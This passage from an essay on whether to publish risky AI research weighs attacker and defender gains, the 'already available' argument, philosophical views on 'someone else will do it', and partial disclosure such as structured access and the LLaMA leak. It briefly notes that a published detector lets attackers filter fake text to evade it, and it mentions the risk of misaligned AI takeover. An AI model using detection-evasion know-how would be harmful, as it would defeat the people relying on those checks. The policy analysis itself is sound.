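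Patel replies that any problem a laboratory must solve before releasing a model is one it must also solve before using the model to build another. This is convincing if the danger is that the model pursues aims of its own, since it could then sabotage the systems it helps to build. It is less convincing about misuse. A model that obeyed every instruction would be a counterexample, because it might be fairly safe among a few hundred vetted employees and very dangerous among millions of strangers.

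The rule could help even without any release, if it led laboratories to stop using models they were afraid to publish. In a compatible recommendation, AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* tentatively advises against delaying public release unless the developer also slows AI development and internal use. It argues that a delay on its own raises the risk that a misaligned AI or a small group takes control.

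Competitors would get newer models to learn from, but Brinton thought the United States could still keep its lead over China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese laboratories six to seven months behind and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. The difference of roughly seven months includes what they gain from espionage and gossip as well as from published models and papers, so openness must account for less than that.

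### How publication helps attackers and defenders

To judge whether publishing AI research reduces misuse, Shevlane and Dafoe compare how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. They consider only deliberate misuse and leave out benefits such as economic growth and public oversight of science. A paper could therefore make misuse more likely and still be worth publishing.

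Publication helps attackers less if they would have got the knowledge anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. It also helps them less if they can't use the research, and some attackers don't follow it, wouldn't understand it, or lack the money or skills to act on it. Defensive research can help attackers too, since the design of a detector may show them how to evade it.

Publication most helps attackers in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Who falls in that zone depends on what researchers publish. Insights help highly capable attackers, code helps less capable ones, and trained weights help those who can't pay for the training.

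Defenders also gain little from a publication if they already know what it contains or can't use it. A warning is redundant when a technology has one obvious misuse, but valuable when a paper identifies one of a system's many hidden weaknesses. Even a new and clear warning reduces harm only if people then look for a solution, an effective one exists, and it reaches those at risk at a reasonable cost.

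A dispute about locks shows why it matters how easily defenders can apply a fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Owners could protect themselves by giving up master keys, but this was expensive and meant changing the locks building by building. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. He came from computer security, where people are used to fixes that spread much more easily.

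The more widely available the knowledge already is, the less protection a paper has to bring about for publication to reduce harm. Suppose 40 groups could carry out an attack after reading a paper, and 10 of them would have worked it out anyway. Suppose too that no targets are protected without the paper, and that harm is proportional to the number of capable groups multiplied by the share of targets left unprotected. Publishing then reduces harm only if it leads to protection for more than three-quarters of the targets, because 40 groups attacking a quarter of the targets do as much harm as 10 groups attacking all of them. If 30 groups would have worked it out anyway, protecting just over a quarter is enough.

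### A software flaw, a pathogen and a faked voice

**A software flaw with a patch.** Attackers may well find a software flaw themselves, since this is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. If the publication includes working attack code, people with very little skill can use it. But the company that makes the software knows that it is responsible for fixing the flaw and can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to most users. If 90% of targets install it, harm in the example above falls from 10 units to 4. Researchers usually warn the company before they publish, so that users aren't exposed while they wait for the patch.

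Few people could discover how to make a dangerous new virus, and many who read the instructions would lack the laboratory skills to follow them. Publication would still help the few who have the skills but couldn't make the discovery themselves. Plenty of scientists would look for a defence, but they might not find one, as decades of unsuccessful work on an HIV vaccine show. If they found no protection at all, harm in the example would rise from 10 units to 40.

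People can improve general defences such as masks without knowing how to make a dangerous virus. Shevlane and Dafoe make the same point about nuclear weapons, where a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone design a better bunker. The case for publishing would be stronger if scientists could develop an effective treatment for the virus in a reasonable time.

In 2019 criminals used AI-generated speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. A state might be able to develop such a tool itself. Most fraudsters would need somebody else's research, but they could use a finished program with little training. The deception works because people recognise one another by voice, a useful habit that is hard to change. Banks, telephone companies and many other organisations have an interest in finding a defence, but none of them can repair this weakness alone.

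Software that detects generated speech or text would help defenders, and publishing a model can help people build it. Researchers at the University of Washington released Grover, a model designed to write fake news, partly for this reason. But when they used a detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect unless they trained the detector on many of them. An attacker with a copy of the detector could do the same filtering. Detecting telephone fraud would also require someone to monitor calls, pay for the computation and deal with false alarms about genuine callers.

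### Why openness protects less in AI

Both sides of the GPT-2 dispute borrowed ideas from computer security. OpenAI called its decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure", the term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, at first criticised OpenAI's delay, saying such models weren't dangerous. When his own team released a model, he accepted that it carried dangers but argued that, as in information security, they were a reason for openness. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two students who replicated GPT-2, pointed out that delays in disclosing software flaws often last only about a month, while OpenAI's lasted several months.

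Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that these lessons carry over to AI. AI automates human activities such as speaking and writing, so its misuse tends to disrupt social life, which is slow and expensive to change. They also think the defenders who matter are sometimes large technology companies, which could probably make the discovery themselves and so would gain little from reading about it. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research helps misuse more than it helps prevent it in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

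EFF had rejected the comparison with software a year earlier and drawn the opposite conclusion. It argued that OpenAI had no "vendor" to warn about believable fake news, because the vulnerability was in society as a whole. In EFF's view, waiting would achieve nothing, and the danger would grow as powerful institutions reproduced the work. It wanted the public to know so that people could develop ways to detect or manage the results. Shevlane and Dafoe agree that society is what needs protecting but expect a warning to do less good, because people who learn that any text might be fake may start to distrust true information too.

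The disagreement is largely about what people can do with a warning, and EFF has a good reply. Some defences against deception don't require anyone to detect AI. A company can require staff to call an executive back on a known number before they transfer money. The rule takes little effort and also works against human impersonators, but a company will adopt it only if it takes the threat seriously. This reply supports telling people that voice cloning works, but it doesn't support giving them the model.

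Shevlane and Dafoe also treat attackers and defenders differently. They insist on counting all potential wrongdoers, not only the most capable, but their example of a defender that would have the knowledge even without publication is Facebook, one of the most capable defenders. Small banks and local newspapers also face deception, and few of them employ AI researchers. If all defenders count, publication looks more useful than the paper suggests, although a small bank would probably get more from clear advice or a finished tool than from a research paper.

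### Speed of repair when AI finds the flaws

AI systems can now find software flaws and write patches for them. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, the competing systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used open-source software, and patched 43 of them. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied patches for 11 such flaws.

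These results suggest that defenders can produce patches in less time than the weeks Shevlane and Dafoe assumed. They don't show that users are protected any sooner, because a program's maintainers still have to check each patch and users still have to install it. If AI finds flaws faster than maintainers can review the patches, known but unpatched flaws will accumulate, and publishing their details would help attackers more than it used to.

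Some digital weaknesses are also slow to fix even when the solution is known. In late 2026 US security agencies issued a statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, joined the government in urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Mowshowitz reported this in *AI #197* while the facts behind the warning were still unclear. Organisations have to find and replace the old encryption across their systems, which takes much longer than installing an update. The warning alone gives them a reason to start, whereas details of how to break the old encryption would mostly help attackers target organisations that haven't finished.

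## The argument that the knowledge is already in many hands

Publishing instructions for breaking an old form of encryption does little to help an attacker who already has them. The availability argument extends this point to research in general. It depends on several premises, any of which can fail.

### The premises and three versions

In full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Publishing a result leads to misuse only if it gives the knowledge to people who would misuse it and would otherwise lack it.
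2. The people who would misuse this result already have it or will soon have it.
3. Publishing it will therefore lead to little misuse.
4. Publishing it will do some good.
5. The authors should therefore publish it.

The fourth step is easy to leave out, but without it the argument shows only that publication is nearly harmless. Most of the dispute is about the second step, which can mean three things:

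- The result is already public. To establish this, an author must show that the same content is in print, in a form that the people who might misuse it can find, understand and use.
- Capable actors have it privately. Here the author must show that these actors really do have it, and also that they account for most of the danger.
- Someone else will publish it soon. This requires an estimate of how soon and how likely that is, and some reason to think the other publication would be just as useful to wrongdoers.

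Evidence for one of these claims does little for the others. An intelligence agency may have a method that no fraudster could find online.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* lists three ways an attacker might get knowledge that a particular team doesn't publish: discovering it, getting it from another attacker, or reading it in somebody else's paper. Knowledge that one attacker holds privately can matter a good deal if attackers share it. A criminal gang that works out a technique can sell it to others that lack the skill to discover it, but a state's secret service has reasons to keep what it knows to itself. The claim that "bad actors already have it" is therefore more persuasive about criminals who trade tools than about governments.

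The argument was common in the dispute over GPT-2. Rowan Zellers, one of the researchers behind the fake-news generator Grover, argued that malicious actors could easily build their own model regardless. Aaron Gokaslan and his fellow student Vanya Cohen replicated GPT-2 partly to show that a malicious actor could do the same, and concluded that publishing only part of such work was futile. Their replication was good evidence about people with similar training and access to computers, but much weaker evidence about people who could run a finished model but couldn't train one. Those people could get one once the students released their copy.

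### The claim that the world is saturated

Some people claim more broadly that so much dangerous information is already public that more can hardly make things worse. In an online debate about catastrophic risks, one writer suggested that the world may already be "saturated" with information hazards, since anyone can look up the genomes of pandemic influenza viruses, and publishing another similar genome adds little. The writer also argued that an idea that occurs to an outsider within a day is probably obvious to specialists, and that an amateur reading Wikipedia is unlikely to think of anything that a hostile state's secret service couldn't. The writer thought it arrogant to suppose that armchair futurists could invent a dozen ways to destroy the world while a rogue state's professional scientists searched obscure forums for ideas.

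Others in the debate strongly disagreed. One cited Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's research on past bioweapons programmes, which found that groups had great difficulty making usable weapons even when they already had a viable pathogen. Having a genome available online does not remove those other difficulties. Another pointed out that many plausible wrongdoers are not sophisticated. Experts are also poor judges of what is obvious to other people, and a typical criminal or terrorist may never think of a step that an expert considers straightforward, but could still learn it from someone who explains it.

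The history of bioweapons supports both sides to some extent. If the main obstacle is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't get from written instructions, then published genomes haven't put weapons within easy reach, and the necessary knowledge isn't already in many hands. But then one more genome wouldn't put weapons within easy reach either. A publication would be dangerous if it removed that obstacle, for instance by replacing a delicate laboratory step with an easy one. Counting how much hazardous information is already public is therefore little help in judging a new publication, because the danger depends on whether it adds something the existing material lacks.

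Wrongly believing that the knowledge is already widespread also does more harm than wrongly believing that it isn't, because people who publish freely as a result help to spread it. The critics therefore asked how confident anyone could be that the knowledge is already widespread, and one couldn't imagine being confident enough to base a strategy on it.

### Counting the less capable groups

Publishing a dangerous method can raise the risk of misuse even if the most capable actors already have it. Suppose ten expert groups have the method, and each has a 0.1% chance of misusing it in any given year. Publication would give it to 1,000 less able groups, each with a 0.01% chance. The expected number of groups misusing it each year would rise from 0.01 to 0.11.

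| Groups | Number | Yearly chance of misuse per group | Expected misuses per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, who have the method already | 10 | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| Less able groups, who get it from the publication | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.10 |
| Total after publication | 1,010 | | 0.11 |

Publication raises the expected rate of misuse elevenfold, from about once a century to about once every nine years, even though the most capable groups gain nothing from it. Each newcomer is only a tenth as likely as an expert group to misuse the method, but there are a hundred times as many newcomers as expert groups.

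This is why Shevlane and Dafoe insist on counting all potential wrongdoers. They accept that states running disinformation campaigns may employ researchers who could do the work on their own. But of the people outside the research community who could rebuild a model from a paper, perhaps few would have had the paper's original insight.

Supporters of publication can reply that expert groups would do more damage. If a misuse by experts is 100 times as harmful, publication raises yearly expected harm from 1 unit to 1.1, an increase of only a tenth. But publication adds 0.1 units with or without this assumption, and the percentage is small only because the existing danger is so large. The benefits of publication should therefore be weighed against the 0.1 units, not the percentage.

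A better reply is that most of the 1,000 groups couldn't use the method. If 990 of them lack the necessary laboratory skill, publication adds only 0.001 expected misuses a year, which raises the total by a tenth. The risk from publication therefore depends more on how many groups could apply the knowledge but not discover it than on whether the best-equipped groups already have it.

Shevlane and Dafoe describe two extreme cases in which many people could use a discovery but not make it themselves. In the "Einstein case", only a handful of the world's best scientists could make the discovery, so almost everyone who can apply it gains from reading it. In the "script kiddie" case, named after unskilled hackers who run other people's programs, the discovery is so easy to apply that publication helps even people with very little ability. The availability argument is strongest for results that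 are fairly easy to discover and hard to use.

### If someone else would publish in a year

Now suppose another team would certainly publish the same method a year later. The 1,000 less able groups would then have it anyway, so publishing first adds harm only during that year, which in the example means 0.1 expected misuses. If nobody else would have published for ten years, publishing first would add 0.1 expected misuses a year, or 1.0 in total.

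The harm from publishing depends heavily on how sure the authors can be that someone else will publish soon. If there is a 50% chance that another team publishes after a year and a 50% chance that nobody does for ten years, publishing now adds 0.55 expected misuses over the decade, more than five times as many as when the rival paper was certain. "Someone will probably publish this soon" is therefore a much weaker argument for publishing than "someone will publish this soon". One participant in the debate about saturation thought it better to delay wide disclosure for as long as possible, except in the rare cases where authors know that another disclosure is imminent, not just possible.

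The figure of 0.1 also holds only if the danger stays the same from year to year. Shevlane and Dafoe note that a publication often triggers further work that makes the method easier to apply. If the yearly number of added misuses grew from 0.1 in the first year after publication to 0.3 in the tenth, publishing a year early would add 0.3 expected misuses over a ten-year period instead of 0.1. This is because the period would include the tenth year after publication, when the danger is greatest, instead of ending at the ninth. If defences improved and the yearly number fell, publishing early would add less than 0.1, unless defenders would have used a year's delay to prepare.

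Authors may also influence how soon others get the knowledge. Bostrom considered a country that is far ahead in military technology and keeps inventing new weapons to stay ahead. Its discoveries leak, and they may leak faster as the gap widens, so its research could speed up its rivals as well. He thought a country already superior in conventional weapons might harm itself by rushing to build a fission bomb long before its enemies could. A leading AI laboratory could be in a similar position. It might truthfully say that its competitors will have a technique within months, but the reason could be that they are copying its earlier work.

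People who worry about accelerating AI development care about when a capability arrives, and anyone who makes this version of the argument concedes most of what these people fear. In their view, a paper that brings a capability forward by several months does harm even if somebody else would have published eventually. One such paper might make little difference, but if ten papers in a row each advance the field by a month, safety researchers have ten months less than they would have had.

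The claim that capable actors already have a result privately is a better answer to the worry that publishing speeds up the race between laboratories. The relevant readers are other competent laboratories, so if all the leading ones already use a training technique, publishing it won't help any of them go faster. It could still help laboratories further behind to catch up, which would make the race closer. Researchers also rarely know which techniques their competitors use, because laboratories keep them secret.

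### Scattered facts, attention and defenders

Information can be public without being readily available. The steps of a dangerous procedure might be scattered across 30 papers, some of which contain errors. Somebody would have to know that the papers belong together, find them, spot the mistakes and fill the gaps. A review article that did this would contain no new facts but could let many more people carry out the procedure. Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "sufficiency" for the degree to which a publication contains everything needed to do harm. One proposed rule is that authors should ask whether an idea would be new to a relatively uninformed wrongdoer, not to an expert, and so avoid highlighting dangerous material buried in the scientific literature.

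A defender of publication might answer that assembling facts is now easy because anyone can ask an AI model to do it. If that's true, the review article adds less. How easy it is depends on the subject and the model's safeguards, and experiments can test this by comparing people's performance with and without AI help. But if a model can turn scattered facts into a usable guide, its developer can't defend releasing it by pointing out that the facts were already public.

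Publication can also create an attention hazard. A procedure in an unread thesis may be harmless for years, then attract imitators within days of a well-known laboratory's press release about it. This objection challenges the first premise, because some people might misuse knowledge they already have only after someone shows them how valuable it is. The objection is weaker when the idea is already famous. For example, another article about criminals cloning voices will alert few criminals who didn't already know it was possible.

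Another objection is that the argument applies to the benefits of publication as well as the harms. If everyone already has the knowledge, publishing it can't do much good either. If a second team would publish the same paper a year later, readers who would use it well also gain only a year. A paper that would do more harm than good is therefore still a bad one to publish, though the stakes are lower.

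The usual reply is that attackers may be better informed than defenders. Fraudsters have a strong reason to look for new tricks and may share them, while the banks they target hear of a trick only after losing money to it. If most fraudsters know something that most banks don't, publishing it mainly informs the banks. Shevlane and Dafoe cite a study by Jacob Shapiro and David Siegel on whether governments should publish information that terrorists could use, such as weaknesses in nuclear power plants. The study found that the effect on security depends on how likely attackers are to have the information already, and on how well the government can use openness to find and fix weaknesses.

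This reply supports the argument only when defenders know less than attackers, which may not be true of defenders at large technology companies. An author who uses the reply should be able to name defenders who lack the knowledge and say what they would do with it.

### A moving baseline

A publication's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what existing tools and sources already allow, so judging it requires a baseline. The baseline can be fixed at what was available on a particular date, or it can move to include every new release as it appears. If it moves, researchers can defend each release by citing the previous one as proof that the knowledge was already available.

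Suppose each release in a series raises the total risk by a tenth. Every author can truthfully say that the latest release makes only a small difference. After 10 releases the risk is 2.6 times the starting level, and after 25 it is nearly 11 times. Nobody decided to accept an elevenfold increase, because no one compared the risk after the latest release with the risk before the first.

Shevlane and Dafoe would avoid this by having authors disregard that another group will soon publish the same research, or that their paper adds only a little to the existing literature. They want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" An author who would not want everyone to publish such small additions should then withhold their own.

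The moving baseline is correct for the narrower question of how much difference a release makes from now on. Nobody can undo the earlier releases, so the relevant comparison is between today's world with the new release and today's world without it. Using a fixed baseline would mean holding the latest author responsible for everything others had already published. It could also lead a laboratory to withhold a useful model that was no more dangerous than ten others anyone could download.

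An author who wants to know what one paper will do needs the moving baseline. Conferences, governments and large laboratories, whose rules cover many releases, also need a fixed one to see how far the total has risen. The case for a fixed baseline is strongest when the earlier releases came from the same organisation. A laboratory that has published five models, each slightly more dangerous than the last, can't reasonably defend the sixth by saying that similar models are already available when it released those models itself.

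### Whether "someone else will do it" is an excuse

An author who expects a result to cause harm may still think that refusing to publish it is pointless, because someone else would publish it. Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, made a similar argument about arms exports in July 2002, when he said that the result of ending them would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply". Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* argues that even moral theories that judge actions by their consequences can't justify this form of argument.

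The philosopher Jonathan Glover thought that the argument "if I don't do it, someone else will" could sometimes justify an act, though less often than people suppose. Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of his 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, begins with a scientist who works on chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research, but points out, correctly, that somebody else would take the job. Glover noted that a hired killer or a torturer could use the same excuse, since someone else will always be willing to do the work. Few people take the excuse seriously in those cases, but he found it very hard to refute for anyone who cares mainly about consequences.

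Glover first separated the claim that an act makes little difference from the claim that it makes none. In his best-known example, 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people are having lunch, and each bandit steals one villager's bowl of 100 beans. The bandits later develop moral scruples, so on their next raid each takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit does any villager a noticeable harm, but the villagers go hungry as before. Glover concluded that when many small acts add up to a noticeable harm, each person is responsible for a fraction of it, which is a hundredth if there are 100 acts. Researchers who publish a series of slightly dangerous papers are in much the same position as the bandits.

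In an election, by contrast, a candidate who has won by 1,000 votes gains nothing from one more, because the line between winning and losing is sharp. Publications can resemble either case. Once a complete and usable recipe is widely known, another copy may add nothing, like the surplus vote. The bandits are the better comparison when each paper makes a method somewhat easier or reaches a few more people.

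Glover accepted that if an act makes no difference, its direct effects give no reason against it. But he thought people overlook side effects. The scientist who refuses the weapons job could do useful research instead. Refusing might also lower the standing of weapons work among colleagues, and it would let the scientist campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. One person's choice also affects how many others do the same, and their choices affect still more people, a process Glover called a spiral. A team that withholds a paper could set off a spiral of restraint in its field, although Glover admitted that it is often impossible to tell where a spiral begins. Side effects can also favour taking the job. A little-known scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by accepting it.

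Glover rejected the popular question "What if everyone did that?", for reasons that also apply to Shevlane and Dafoe's rule. Drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, he argued that the question has to describe the act fully. If every qualified biologist took a weapons job whenever an equally qualified person would otherwise take it, nothing would change. Leaving out what other people will do can lead to disastrous decisions, such as one country disarming while its enemies don't.

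Shevlane and Dafoe's rule is therefore safer for those who can influence a whole field than for a lone author. The organisers of a large conference can change what many teams publish, so they shouldn't treat publication by others as inevitable. An unknown researcher usually lacks that influence. If a rival is about to publish a result with no safeguards, and the researcher is ready to publish it with a warning and a detection tool, following the rule could leave everyone worse off.

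Glover also considered whether fairness requires people to do their part when their contribution changes nothing. He thought it unfair to stop pushing a car, because the others then have to push harder, but not unfair to skip a vote, because that doesn't make voting harder for anyone else. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) objects that people who care about fairness think unfairness is bad whether or not it burdens anyone. In research, publishing a result that other teams are holding back often does burden them, because the team that publishes gets the credit they gave up.

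### Parfit's two answers

Derek Parfit agreed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it matters what would have happened otherwise. Suppose I can save either J's life or K's arm, and I know that someone else will certainly save J if I don't, but nobody else can save K's arm. I should save the arm, because J will be saved either way. By the same reasoning, an author whose paper changes nothing has not harmed anyone in the sense that matters.

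But this seems to excuse people too easily when several act together. Kagan (2011) identifies a problem here even for people who care only about results, because the results are bad if enough people do something, yet it seems to make no difference whether any one of them does it. Parfit imagined two people, X and Y, who shoot a man at the same moment. Either bullet would have killed him, so each shooter can say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. He proposed that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference by itself. To avoid blaming bystanders, he counted only the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by acting differently. On this view, if two laboratories publish the same dangerous method on the same day, neither can use the other's publication as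 an excuse.

Parfit later changed his mind. His unfinished draft *What We Together Do* (1988) argues that we never need to appeal to what people do together. If each gunman's shot made no difference, then, judged by all the facts, neither individually acted wrongly, although the two together did. But people have to act on what they have reason to believe, and they are rarely certain what others will do. When holding back requires no sacrifice, it can't make the outcome worse, and it will make the outcome better if enough others hold back too. So each person ought to hold back if there is even the slightest chance that enough others will.

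This answer is more practical for authors because it replaces the question of shared guilt with a probability. Suppose a team is 95% sure that a rival will publish the same method at the same time, and that otherwise nobody else would publish it for ten years. In the earlier example, publishing adds 1.0 expected misuses over the decade if nobody else publishes. Since there is a 5% chance of that, the team's decision to publish still adds 0.05 expected misuses, half as many as the ten expert groups would cause in that time.

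Withholding a paper usually has some downside, and Parfit recognised that even a small one changes the problem. If the rival publishes anyway, the team may have given up its credit for no purpose, but readers lose hardly anything, since they have the rival's paper. Readers lose the benefits only if the rival also holds back, which is exactly when restraint prevents the misuse. Uncertainty about the rival therefore reduces the public's expected loss and expected protection by the same proportion. The team, however, loses the credit whatever the rival does. Authors who say that someone else would publish anyway may be describing a good reason for wanting to be first, but being first mostly benefits the authors themselves.

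Parfit also discussed gunmen who agree beforehand that both will shoot. Each can say at the moment of firing that the other's bullet would have been enough, but by agreeing, each made the other more likely to fire. Laboratories can get into a similar position without a formal agreement. If each announces that it will publish because its competitors will, the announcements make it more likely that they all publish.

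### Clean hands

Some people would refuse to publish a dangerous result even if they were certain that publishing it would change nothing. Glover named this attitude after Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a brave person could let lies come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover admired people who live this way but thought their decisions could still be wrong. When refusing makes the outcome worse, other people are harmed so that one person can avoid taking part.

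MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*, discusses the same problem in career choice. He argues that every moral theory should recognise making a difference as one important consideration, and he also considers objections to morally controversial careers based on harm and personal integrity. A researcher who rejects consequentialism can therefore give weight to the argument that someone else will publish a result anyway, and still think that some results are wrong to publish.

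Glover worried that his own view would do harm if it became popular, since people tend to favour their own interests when they judge whether an act matters. One of his answers was that ordinary people see through the excuse that a single act makes no difference more easily than philosophers fear. He had seen an anti-litter poster on which each falling scrap of paper said that it would make no difference by itself. Researchers may be less clear-sighted about their own papers, because they gain from publishing and so have a reason to overestimate how soon somebody else would publish the same work.

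### Where the argument is strongest

The argument is strongest when the result is already public, mainly because people other than the author can check that. An author can point to the earlier source, compare it with the new paper step by step, and ask someone with modest skills to try to find and use it. The argument fails if the new paper is easier to follow than the original, fills a gap in it, or reaches many people who would never have seen it. It also applies only to the parts that are already public, so a published description of how to build a model doesn't justify releasing the trained weights.

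The claim that capable actors already have the result privately is much harder to check, because those who have it usually hide the fact. The argument is most convincing when only highly capable actors could use the knowledge, so that publication creates few new dangers. It fails in cases like the invented example, where many weaker groups could use a method they couldn't have discovered.

It is reasonable to predict that someone else will publish soon when the prediction rests on a specific event, such as a rival's paper due at a conference next month. A general belief that progress is inevitable is poor evidence, since an inevitable discovery may still be ten years away. Even a correct prediction excuses only the harm that occurs after the other publication.

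## The case for partial disclosure

An author who expects a rival to publish within a year still has options between publishing everything today and publishing nothing. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and other groups, treats openness as a spectrum. A team can vary which parts of its work it releases, when and to whom, and it can let people use a model without giving them a copy. The Partnership thinks open publication is probably right in most cases. For the rest, it claims only that partial disclosure makes misuse harder and allows time to prepare.

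### Delay and staged release

*When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* (Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley) describes a dinner that the Partnership on AI and OpenAI hosted soon after OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2. The guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company. They had to decide whether to publish the paper, code, training data and trained model for an invented breakthrough, such as a system that generated realistic video or one that found software flaws.

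The exercise suggested that one company's refusal to publish might delay similar research by only a few months or years, because other laboratories could publish their own, so it made more sense to ask what defences people could prepare in that time. Several guests doubted that a company could keep a large project secret for long, and many thought it easier to prevent misuse while designing a project than after finishing it. In an unscientific survey of 20 researchers, some favoured openness in almost all cases, others review before publication, and the rest sharing within trusted groups. They agreed that any restrictions on publication should follow common standards instead of each organisation's own rules.

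The Partnership lists several ways to end a delay:

- In a delayed release, the team publishes once it is satisfied that protections are in place.
- In a timed release, it announces the publication date in advance.
- In an evented release, it waits for something to happen, such as another group coming close to publishing similar work.
- With periodic evaluation, it commits only to a date on which it will reconsider.

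A temporary restriction may never end. This is most likely with a delayed release, because the team itself judges whether the protections are good enough, and with periodic evaluation, because the team can keep deciding to wait. A timed release is easier to enforce because everyone knows when the team has broken its promise, but the date may come before the defences are ready. Waiting can also backfire if a competitor uses the time to launch a similar system without protections.

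Staged release means publishing a model or result in steps, with time between them to observe the effects. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, starting with the smaller versions. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, objects that model size is a very imprecise control, because the small versions of GPT-2 were worse at useful tasks as well as harmful ones. Staged release also works only if danger increases gradually. If only the largest version can do something harmful, watching how people use the smaller ones won't reveal it.

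### Redaction

Redaction removes dangerous details from a publication. It works best when readers can judge the conclusion without the details that an attacker needs. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) compares it to how drug companies publish their trial protocols and side-effect data but not how they make the drug.

Shevlane doubts that redaction can separate good uses of a technology from bad ones. In his view, readers either know too little to use the technology or know enough to use it for anything. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose developers thought its replies were often offensive. They released the model without the final piece of code needed to produce text, so only people who found a substitute online could use the chatbot, and they could use it without restriction. This is a strong objection to redacting a tool that people are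 meant to use, but a weaker one when the aim is only to let readers assess the evidence.

### Vetted researchers and the LLaMA leak

A team can also share the sensitive parts with people it trusts, who can look for errors or work on defences. But it is hard to decide whom to trust. As the Partnership notes, anyone can claim to be working on ways to detect fake video. Checking such claims takes resources and can lead to accusations of gatekeeping. A researcher at a famous university is easy to check, so vetting tends to favour large institutions over independent researchers and small colleges.

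Recipients can also pass on their copies. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, to researchers it approved case by case. Within days of the announcement, the full model was available on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, the files spread quickly after someone posted a link on the message board 4chan. Meta said its approach still balanced responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution disagreed, saying the model was still relatively closed to the public but "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out".

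Hawley (2023) and fellow US senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta that June, arguing that it should have known LLaMA would spread. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered letting them use the model on Meta's computers instead. They also acknowledged that having the full model allows research that is harder on closed systems. The examples they gave of how people had used LLaMA were fairly mild, such as automating conversations on the dating app Tinder. The leak is therefore good evidence that Meta lost control of its model, but only weak evidence that it caused serious harm.

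The risk of a leak depends heavily on the number of recipients. If each has an independent 1% chance of leaking a file, the chance of at least one leak is about 3% with three recipients and over 99% with 500. The LLaMA leak is a good reason not to distribute dangerous weights to a large group of approved researchers, but a much weaker reason not to give them to three people who will check a result.

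### Structured access

Structured access lets people use a model under controls without receiving a copy. Shevlane distinguishes controls on use from controls on modification and reproduction. Both are necessary, because someone who can alter or rebuild a model can remove its safeguards.

His main example is GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, which OpenAI kept on its own servers. Approved users sent it text over the internet and received replies. OpenAI classed some uses, such as extracting keywords, as generally safe, banned others, such as spam, and judged the rest individually. Because every request passed through its servers, OpenAI could watch for violations, block users and change the rules later. A developer can also limit the number of requests, which makes it harder to train an imitation on the model's replies. A developer loses these controls once users have their own copies.

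The drawback for science is that outsiders can't examine the model's internal workings. Shevlane suggests that a researcher could send an analysis program to the developer, who would run it on the model and return the results. This would allow more research, but the researcher would have to trust the developer to run the program on the right model and report the results honestly.

Running such a service may also be too burdensome for many university laboratories. Shevlane proposes a shared platform that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who may use which models. This would help small laboratories release models safely, but people seeking access would still depend on the platform's decisions.

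Critics object that structured access concentrates power in the hands of developers. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. He adds that publishing a model lets everyone use it but gives nobody a say in how others use it, and that many AI tools mainly help people who are already powerful. Employees, for example, can't turn a company's surveillance system on their boss. This is a good answer to the claim that open models automatically spread power, but it doesn't help a researcher whom a developer has refused access, unless someone outside the company can overrule the decision.

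### Explaining a restriction

A company can also call a result dangerous when it really wants to protect a product. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) acknowledges that outsiders struggle to tell the two motives apart. One remedy is to publish that a restriction exists and the reasons for it.

Navaie proposes that whoever approves a restriction should record who could misuse the material and how, how likely and harmful that would be, which safeguards are feasible, how much the team will release, and when someone will review the decision. A public log would list the kinds of material withheld, the review date and the names of those who approved the restriction. Anyone could challenge a restriction, for example because its review date had passed, and a challenge would lead to a second review. This would make it harder for a restriction to become permanent through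 neglect, although reviewers could still keep renewing it. The log can also create an attention hazard, because an attacker may learn what to look for from an entry specific enough to challenge.

The Partnership's 2021 white paper treats restrictions as the last step in a longer process. It makes six recommendations:

- Researchers should report more in their papers, including what the work contributes and why they did it, its possible consequences, and how much computing it used.
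- Researchers should make discussion of these consequences a normal part of their work.
- Research leaders should review possible consequences early, while a project can still change.
- Research leaders should commend people who identify harmful consequences.
- Conferences and journals should have peer reviewers assess whether authors have engaged seriously with the consequences.
- Conferences and journals should set up a separate review of risky papers, which could lead to redaction, staged release or limiting the code to vetted people.

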